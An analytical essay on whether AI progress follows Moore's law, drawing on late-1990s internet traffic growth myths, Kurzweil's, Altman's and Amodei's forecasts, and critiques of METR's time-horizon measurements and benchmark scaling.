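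In 2010 Odlyzko asked engineers why they had not corrected the false growth figure, and collected their answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers at small companies had often believed it because their own traffic was growing so fast. One remembered 1,000-fold growth in two years. Experienced engineers at large networks had concluded by the late 1990s that the figure was false, but hesitated to embarrass a colleague in public. The operator Genuity kept quiet because outsiders might have taken slower growth as a sign that it was losing customers. Inside companies, the figure also helped managers get money for expansion without much scrutiny.

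AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while two of the company's researchers were publishing estimates that it only doubled. One of the researchers, Odlyzko, met the division's staff at the end of 2000 and persuaded them that the lower figure was right. Many seemed disappointed. Their own traffic was growing fourfold a year, which was faster than the market, but the tenfold figure had made them appear to be falling behind.

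The industry had also made forecasts that were too low. Around 1990, voice calls made up most network traffic and grew by about 10% a year, so planners expected total demand to grow at that pace. Computer data was growing much faster, but there was too little of it to noticeably affect the total. Once data made up most of the traffic, the whole network grew about as fast as data did. After repeated surprises like this, planners had some reason to distrust cautious forecasts.

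### People online

The number of internet users cannot exceed the world's population, so its growth should follow a logistic curve. The share of people online was 15% in 2005 and passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), which cites the ITU. In November 2026, the ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76%, were online, up from 6.1 billion, or 74%, a year earlier.

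A logistic curve that passes through the first and last of these points and levels off at 100% has a growth rate k of 0.14 and is steepest in 2017.

| Year | Share online, ITU | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 15% | 15% |
| 2009 | 25% | 23% |
| 2019 | 50% | 55% |
| 2025 | 74% | 73% |
| 2026 | 76% | 76% |

The logistic curve fits fairly well for a formula with only two adjustable numbers. An exponential through the points for 2005 and 2009 would have passed 100% in 2020. The logistic curve, extended to 2030, gives 85%.

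Even here, the ceiling is not quite certain. Some people are too young to go online, and others may never want to. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, and a curve with that ceiling fits about as well and gives 83% for 2030. The world curve also combines countries at very different stages. Only 32% of people in low-income countries are online, and how soon the rest join depends on prices, electricity and skills, which the formula does not include. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) already described progress as slowing.

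### Traffic in 2025 and 2026

Total traffic is the number of users times the traffic per user. Only the number of users has a clear ceiling, so traffic can keep growing after nearly everyone is online. In 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko expected traffic to keep doubling every year until 2010 and proposed this as a kind of Moore's law for data. Some analysts at the time already expected growth to fall to 50% a year by about 2005.

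Those analysts were right about the direction. *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008), a blog post, reports that by then Odlyzko himself put growth at 50 to 60% a year, but objects that he looked only at public data. Growth has since slowed much further. The ITU estimates that fixed connections carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025, up 18% from 6.2 the year before, and that mobile networks carried another 1.5. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by an average of 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%. The previous year's edition, ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong, with mobile broadband data growing faster* (2024), gave 15.2% and 19.6%, so the pace has hardly changed.

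Mobile traffic is therefore catching up with fixed traffic, as one might expect from Edholm's law, but at these rates it would take about sixty years to draw level.

In its newest figures for 2026, the ITU estimates mobile data use per subscription in high-income countries at 20 gigabytes a month, about 12% more than the 17.9 in its 2025 edition. In low-income countries, the estimate rose 55%, from 2.2 to 3.4 gigabytes. The ITU revises its older estimates every year, so part of either increase may be a correction.

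At 16% a year, fixed traffic grows 1.8-fold in four years, whereas traffic on the backbones of the late 1990s grew roughly 16-fold in the same length of time. But monthly traffic on fixed connections rose by about 92 million terabytes in 2025 alone, at least 2,600 times everything that American backbones carried in December 2000. If traffic on those backbones had really doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have passed the whole world's 2025 traffic in early 2002.

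## Why do people compare AI with Moore's law?

The network builders of the late 1990s applied one company's growth rate to the whole internet. People who compare AI with Moore's law take a bigger step, from the history of one technology to the future of another. They seldom write out the whole argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Some measure of AI progress has grown by a steady factor for years.
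2. Comparable trends in computing outlived repeated predictions of their end, because new methods replaced exhausted ones.
3. Similar forces act on AI.
4. Continued growth is therefore the default expectation, and anyone who predicts a stop must give the reason.

The first three claims could all be true and growth could still stop next year, because the argument only concerns what to expect without better information. It does answer critics who object only that exponential growth must end at some point. Everyone agrees with that, but it doesn't tell us what will happen in the next five years.

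### Kurzweil's longer curve

The most ambitious version of the comparison is older than today's AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. His chart starts with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses and moves on to relays (electromagnetic switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Moore's law covers only chips, the last of these five "paradigms". Each paradigm follows an S-curve, and the next takes over when the curve flattens.

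According to Big Think, critics object that Kurzweil's forecasts depend on Moore's law continuing. Kurzweil agreed that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Even on a logarithmic axis, his points curve upwards. By his reckoning, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year around 2000. He explains the acceleration with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers speed up the growth of knowledge:

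V = a × W and W′ = b × V

where W′ is the growth of W per unit of time, and a and b are constants. Together they give W′ = a × b × W, which is ordinary exponential growth at the rate a × b. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, so that W′ = b × N × V. The growth rate becomes a × b × N and rises exponentially itself.

Kurzweil assumes in this model that progress doesn't get harder as knowledge accumulates, but for chips it did. Bloom and colleagues found that the extra research effort, which should speed up progress under Kurzweil's model, was only just enough to keep chip density growing at the same rate.

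Kurzweil extends the exponential growth of computing to technology as a whole. He argues that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He calls the result the Singularity, change so fast and deep that it breaks with all earlier history. He called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and hoped to get the software by copying the brain, which robots the size of blood cells would scan from inside by about 2030. AI developers have since made a lot of progress by training models on text instead.

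One of Kurzweil's examples shows why the argument is worth considering. When scientists began sequencing the human genome, critics calculated that the job would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. The project was planned to take fifteen years and finished slightly early. If speed doubles every year, a job that would take 1,000 years at the first year's pace takes ten.

### One smooth trend, or a break?

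The economist William Nordhaus traced a similar series back to calculation by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. That supports Kurzweil on the scale of the change. But Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when progress became much faster.

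A sudden break and a gradual acceleration can look alike on a chart, especially if the points are scattered, but they lead to different forecasts. If the speed-up came from a single event, such as the arrival of electronic computers, there is no reason to expect the pace to keep rising afterwards. Kurzweil's fitted formula has the pace still rising, with the doubling time falling from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days at MIT and would do so again within 25 years. A billionfold gain is 30 doublings. The first 30 had taken roughly forty years, or 16 months each, and the next 30 would have to take 10 months each.

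The slowdowns in chips count against Kurzweil's claim that computing progress keeps accelerating. In the late 1990s, the official US price index for microprocessors fell fast enough to match a yearly doubling in computing per dollar. By 2011–2015 it was falling only 3% a year, when Kurzweil's formula required 49%. The index is an imperfect test because it leaves out graphics processors, which kept improving quickly, and because Nordhaus found that official statistics understate the fall in the cost of computing. But the index would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for the trend to be accelerating. Kurzweil seems to have written at the end of an unusually fast decade and mistaken its pace for the latest stage of a permanent acceleration.

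Kurzweil's chart probably couldn't have revealed a problem like this. Katja Grace (2017), who tried to measure recent hardware prices for the research group AI Impacts, found conflicting numbers everywhere. She suspected that long charts look meaningful because they cross ten or fifteen orders of magnitude (powers of ten), so it hardly matters if each point is off by as many as three. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, or ten years of progress at the pace Kurzweil gave for 2001. A chart with errors that large can show that computing became vastly cheaper over a century, but not whether growth sped up or slowed down in a given decade. Kurzweil's choice of famous machines makes the trend even harder to judge, because machines tend to become famous by being ahead of their time.

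What matters most for the comparison with AI is that new methods have often replaced exhausted ones, but only some of them sustained the old rate of growth. Electronics replaced relays and brought faster growth. Heat-assisted recording came too late to keep disk density growing at its earlier rate. The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected did arrive in flash memory, but they have not returned processors to their old pace.

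### Altman on prices

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. He reasoned that labour makes up much of the cost of most things, and that AI will do more and more of that labour. The essay is mainly about social policy. Altman expected wealth to shift from workers to the owners of companies and land, and he proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to all adult citizens.

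The arithmetic of Amdahl's law also applies to his forecast for housing, because the price of a house cannot keep halving if only some of its inputs get cheaper. Suppose a house costs $300,000, of which $120,000 is for the land. Halving the price every two years would bring it down to about $9,400 in ten years. But if AI made the labour and materials free and the price of the land stayed the same, the house would still cost $120,000. Altman's later essay, *Three Observations* (2025), is more careful on this point, predicting that many goods will become dramatically cheaper but that land and luxury goods may become more expensive.

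Altman's 2025 essay compares the falling price of AI itself with Moore's law. He says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and calls this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gives as doubling every 18 months. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law* gives the usual two years. The 18-month figure is for processor performance, and Moore attributed it to Dave House. The mix-up makes little difference to the comparison, because doubling every 18 months is growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year and doubling every two years is about 1.4, while Altman's claim for AI is 10.

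Altman's evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. He cites the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, and says it fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 16 to 18 months, that is 30-fold to 40-fold a year, so the example does not illustrate the tenfold rule very well. It also compares only two products, both from OpenAI. And companies set their own prices, which can fall because competition has cut their margins.

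The same essay makes a claim about ability that fits Moore's law less neatly. Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If I is intelligence and R the resources, and R grows exponentially from R₀ by a yearly factor g, then

I = a × log R = a × log R₀ + a × t × log g

and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Exponential spending buys linear progress. Altman closes the gap with another claim, that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon. The chip industry faced the same problem under Rock's law, when sales had to keep doubling to pay for ever costlier factories. It could point to decades of rising sales as evidence that they would. Altman's essay gives no measurements for the value of intelligence, though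 this claim has to carry the investment.

### Schrittwieser and Amodei on ability

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, compared sceptics of AI progress to people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because few were ill yet. He wrote that observers see a model make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, even though models could not do it at all a year or two earlier. The length of tasks that models can complete had been doubling every seven months. Extending that trend, he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 and to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

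Schrittwieser's forecast for 2026 held up reasonably well. One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* reports an experiment by the research institute Epoch in which the model Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. One success doesn't show that the model can do this reliably, and the wide range shows how rough the estimate of human time is. But the result is at least as good as the forecast, and someone judging only by the models of 2024 would hardly have expected it.

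His comparison with COVID-19 is less helpful. An epidemic grows exponentially at first because each patient infects others, and epidemiologists can estimate the growth rate from contacts and infections. Growth slows once enough people are immune or change their behaviour. The early weeks of 2020 show why it is a mistake to dismiss small numbers that double quickly, but they don't help us estimate how many doublings are left.

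At a summit in India in February 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, likened the progress of AI to a "Moore's law for intelligence", according to American Bazaar. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in January, reports that he described cognitive ability as doubling every 4 to 12 months, depending on the metric.

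A doubling of cognitive ability is hard to define. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described the models as moving from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to doctoral and professional work. These stages have an order but no measurable distances between them, so nobody can compute a doubling time from them. He also said that AI developers find that scores in mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, which agrees with Altman's rule. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that scaling laws, the measured relations between resources and performance, predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows.

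Descriptions of AI progress as linear and as exponential can both be right if they use different units. For example, if each extra point on a test corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model can handle, then models whose scores rise in a straight line will show exponential growth in task length. Whether AI ability grows exponentially therefore depends a good deal on the choice of unit. Moore never had to make that choice, because transistors can simply be counted.

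Amodei uses "the end of the exponential" to mean that AI is close to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, not that methods are running out. In June he wrote that this was likely if the scaling laws held for only a year or two more, so his forecast does not need decades of growth. He told Patel that he was 90% sure of getting there within ten years, and named turmoil inside the companies, or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, as things that could go wrong. He was a little less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he allowed that powerful AI could be "considerably further out" than one or two years.

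Amodei treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate exponential, slower than the growth in AI's abilities. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Amodei pointed out that the size of the world economy limits this growth. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion, it would reach $100 trillion after four years, close to the whole world's annual output.

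| Author and year | What changes | Claimed pace | Over ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing speed per dollar | Doubles every year, and accelerating | More than 1,000-fold growth |
| Altman, 2021 | Price of housing, food, education | Halves every two years | Falls to 1/32 |
| Altman, 2025 | Price of a given level of AI | Falls tenfold every year | Falls to one ten-billionth |
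| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Length of task a model can complete | Doubles every seven months | About 145,000-fold growth |
| Amodei, 2026 | Cognitive ability | Doubles every 4 to 12 months | 1,000-fold to 1 billion-fold growth |

The rows measure different things, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A tenfold fall in price could come entirely from models becoming cheaper to run, without becoming more capable. The extrapolations in the last column also quickly go far beyond current experience. Amodei reports a task length of four hours for Opus 4.5, and growth by a factor of 145,000 from there leads to tasks that would take a person about 290 years of full-time work.

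Altman and Amodei both run companies that raise money on the expectation of rapid growth, as the fibre companies did. They may still be right, but this is a reason to prefer growth rates that outsiders can check, as Coffman and Odlyzko checked those for internet traffic.

### Which technologies should AI be compared with?

A forecaster who knows little about a new case can start from how a group of similar cases, called a reference class, turned out. The comparison with Moore's law uses a reference class with very few members. In *Moore's Curse* (2015), Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, argued that the success of chips has given people unrealistic expectations of technology in general, most of which improves by a few per cent a year. American corn yields, for example, have grown by about 2% a year since 1950. At that rate yields rise by 22% in a decade, whereas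 transistor counts grow 32-fold at Moore's later pace of doubling every two years.

Travel between continents is Smil's most instructive case. Large ocean liners moved at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 flew at 885. Speed grew by 5.6% a year for almost sixty years, through a complete change from ships to jets. Airliners still fly at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, whereas extending the trend from 1958 to 2026 would have given about 36,000, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit.

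Supersonic flight was the next method for making air travel faster, and Concorde used it to carry passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But Concorde burned so much fuel that few people could afford to fly on it. In the terms Denning and Lewis used for computing, progress continued at the level of the machine but failed at the level of adoption.

Few people would now use airliner speed as a template, and this is a problem for the second premise, because people remember and name the trends that lasted and stop discussing the ones that stalled. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 fast-growing technologies are durable, with a 90% chance of keeping their pace through any given decade, and the other 950 have a 40% chance. After five decades, about 39 are still on trend, of which about 30 are durable, and a technology in this group has a 78% chance of lasting another decade.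 After only one decade, 425 are still on trend but just 45 of them are durable, so a typical survivor has a 45% chance of lasting another decade.

The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates why the record of chips alone is not enough to predict AI's progress. Five decades of steady growth were good evidence that chips were an unusual case. Amodei says the evidence for AI's scaling laws covers just over a decade. Being as confident about AI would require showing that it is the same kind of technology as chips.

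### AI runs on chips, and it is software

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply to Smil that AI does belong with chips. Plant growth limits corn, and air resistance limits aircraft. Engines and power stations can never be more than 100% efficient, so a machine at 40% can double its efficiency little more than once. Computing started very far from its physical limits, because a bit can be stored or moved with ever less material and energy. AI models run on chips and gain from every improvement in them. A model is also software, which anyone with the files can copy at almost no cost.

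This means corn and airliners are no longer the obvious comparison for AI. It also explains how yearly gains of 50% or more are possible, which the general claim that technology improves slowly cannot explain.

But chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Altman claims that the price of AI falls tenfold each year, which is 3.3 halvings. If chips still doubled what a dollar buys every two years, they would account for half of one halving a year, or 15% of the total. If they improved only as fast as TSMC's recent transistor density, which doubles every nine or ten years, they would account for about 3%. Specialised designs add something, but most of the fall must come from better methods and lower margins, and the transistor's long record is not evidence about either.

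Software has no typical rate of progress either. The *'experience curve' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists a paper on Proebsting's law, the claim that advances in compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, double computing power every 18 years. That is about 4% a year, well within Smil's range for ordinary technologies. By contrast, the mathematician Robert Bixby reported in 2002 that better methods had made programs for solving linear planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, more than a thousand times faster in about fifteen years.

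Information technology is the better reference class, but the technologies in it do not always improve at a steady pace. Clock speed, disk density and the capacity of a single fibre all grew fast for a time and then slowed sharply. Many technologies in this class grow fast for a decade or two, but few keep growing by the same factor for half a century, as the transistor count did. A critic who expects AI to stall next year therefore has to explain why, but so does anyone who extrapolates its growth to 2050. The case for growth to 2050 has to include what will replace today's methods and who will pay for it.

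## Do measures of AI ability grow exponentially?

The comparison with Moore's law starts from the claim that some measure of AI progress has grown by a steady factor for years. People who make this claim usually point to a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. The chart shows the length of software tasks that each leading model can complete with a 50% success rate, and it is the source of Schrittwieser's seven-month doubling. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* places the chart in the tradition of Moore's law and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other on it.

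### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks from programming, machine learning and computer security that a program can score. One of the easiest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of a 30-fold gain, takes eight hours.

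METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

The AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

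p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in human time. The fit supplies h and β. This is a logistic curve running downhill, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, a model has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task.

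Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fitted a straight line. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't build in exponential growth, and the data could have shown a different pattern.

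The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, which serves as a measure of how hard a task is. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Doubling every seven months, or every three?

The table gives rounded horizons for five models. The first is from Kwa and colleagues, and the other four are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

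| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) then found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 89 days for the period since 2024. Doubling every 196 days gives 3.6-fold growth in one year and 48-fold growth in three. Doubling every 89 days gives 17-fold growth in one year and about 5,000-fold growth in three.

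A dashboard by Poleg lists later METR fits with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later figure of 129 days.

If the newer figures are right, the horizon has grown faster than exponentially, because its growth factor has risen. But this estimated acceleration depends heavily on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of the preceding few months could be a statistical artefact.

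The evidence is firmer over the longer period from o1 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time would be 4.8 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is only 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it is 66 hours. Even 4.8 months is shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in o1's horizon, but some acceleration seems likely.

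METR also corrected a mistake in March 2026 involving regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the faster rate, so it matters much less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

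### When models outgrow the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Few of its tasks are long enough, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

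Counting transistors works the same way on a large chip as on a small one, but to measure more capable AI, METR has to invent harder tasks and find people to do them. Timing a person on a month-long task is expensive even once. If the chart had simply stopped at 16 hours, a careless reader could have mistaken the end of the measurements for the end of the growth.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks than the original set, and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's account of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR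 asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why a test score can't grow exponentially

Before METR's chart, the usual evidence of AI progress was benchmark scores. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep doubling. If one model scores 60%, no later model can double that score, however much better it is.

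Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical question (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every year. Starting from odds of 1 to 27, the yearly scores are 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96%. The odds grow exponentially, while the score follows a logistic curve. Although the underlying improvement keeps the same pace throughout, the score rises by 25 points a year in the middle, which looks like a breakthrough, and by only 6 at the end, which looks like stagnation.

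Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models get nearly everything right. They then write a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this made it impossible to draw a long trend line. METR solved the problem by combining easy and hard tasks and measuring them all by how long they take humans.

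### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Epoch solved the same problem differently, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method comes from item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It uses the pattern of results to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. A test counts as hard if only high-scoring models pass it, and doing well on hard tests gives a model a high score.

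In this kind of calculation, the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change that chance, nor would stretching the whole scale and adjusting the formula to match. The scale's zero and the size of one point are therefore arbitrary. Nguyen and Fithian write that because Epoch doesn't tie its scale to an outside quantity such as human time, it can include many more benchmarks, but the result is harder to interpret.

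Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, after growing at roughly half that pace before. Since then the index has looked linear, while METR's horizon looks exponential, but the two can describe the same progress in different units. Suppose that the horizon H doubles with every 5 points on an index C. Then

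H = H₀ × 2^(C/5)

where H₀ is the horizon of a model with an index of zero. If C rises by 15 points a year, H doubles three times a year and grows eightfold.

A change of pace on one scale is easier to interpret, because the ratio between the new and old slopes stays the same even if every point is made twice as large. Anthropic's own version of the index has changed pace, according to a METR report of 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If each point still multiplied task length by the same factor, this would cut the doubling time of the horizon almost in half.

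Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for the 1.9 estimate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released and was about 1.7 without them. He concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace seem faster. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

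### What one doubling means

Transistor counts add up units of the same kind, but METR measures tasks in hours of human work, and the number of hours depends on who does the task. When METR tried its method on real changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Most of METR's times come from people who, like the contractors, had no prior knowledge of the project. If the same ratio held for tasks of 12 hours, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours when measured by the time someone who knows the code would take.

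If the error were a constant ratio, it would move the whole line on METR's chart down without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to well-known programs. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were annotators' estimates, which were too low, especially for the easiest repairs. Early models could do only those repairs, so their horizons came out too short and later progress looked faster than it was.

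One of Nathan Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, is that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In the original study they made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded, and METR counted only the successes towards task length. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the newer set METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. Witkin is right that such times are too unreliable to give an exact horizon. They are less of a problem for the broad trend, because even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, and the horizon has doubled more than fourteen times since GPT-2.

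In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, considers human time a flawed measure of difficulty. He praises the tasks themselves, one of which is a payment program that took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. But some tasks take long because they are laborious rather than difficult. METR tries to exclude the plainest cases. For example, it does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Human time also predicts the models' failures fairly well. In the original data, the logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

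But the relationship isn't uniform. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then estimated how difficulty rose with human time without assuming, as METR had, a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Difficulty did rise roughly in a straight line for most task lengths, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

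This revised scale also fits held-out data better than METR's. It suggests that some of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through those lengths, took relatively little improvement in ability. It does not explain the growth since o1, which already had a horizon of 40 minutes.

### "Eighteen times more capable"

Opus 4.6 has 18 times the horizon of o1, but the formula for p does not imply that it is 18 times more capable. People often mistake a ratio of horizons for a ratio of ability. The table uses β = 0.86, a typical value, for both models.

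| Length of task | Success rate of o1 | Success rate of Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.7% | 1.04 |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 92% | 1.8 |
| 12 hours | 8% | 50% | 6.5 |
| 100 hours | 1.3% | 14% | 10.5 |

The newer model has a 50% chance of success on tasks 18 times as long, but its chance of success is never 18 times as high on tasks of the same length. On one-minute tasks it is barely better, because there was little left to gain. On long tasks it is many times more likely to succeed. Its odds of success are 12 times as high in every row, though this figure depends on β. The last row goes far beyond what METR's tasks can test.

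Projections to 2030 magnify this mistake. If growth continues by a factor of 3.6 a year, in four years a model would have a 50% chance of completing tasks about 170 times as long as before, provided such tasks can still be scored. That doesn't mean it would have 170 times as much ability, let alone finish 170 times as much work.

### Half the time is not often enough

Marcus and Witkin both object to the 50% bar, a success rate that few employers would accept from a programmer. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are 4 to 6 times shorter. On METR's older tasks, for example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

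Requiring 80% success instead of 50% barely affects the growth rate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, a gap of 2.3 doublings. A model's 80% horizon therefore roughly matches the best 50% horizon from 15 months earlier on the long-run trend, or from about seven months earlier on the trend since 2024. The objection casts doubt on statements about what a model can do now, but does little to weaken the claim of exponential growth.

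For work where mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low. With β at 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be under four minutes. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar but has not shown this.

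Failure is also less random than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Witkin's broader complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. As METR itself says, a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

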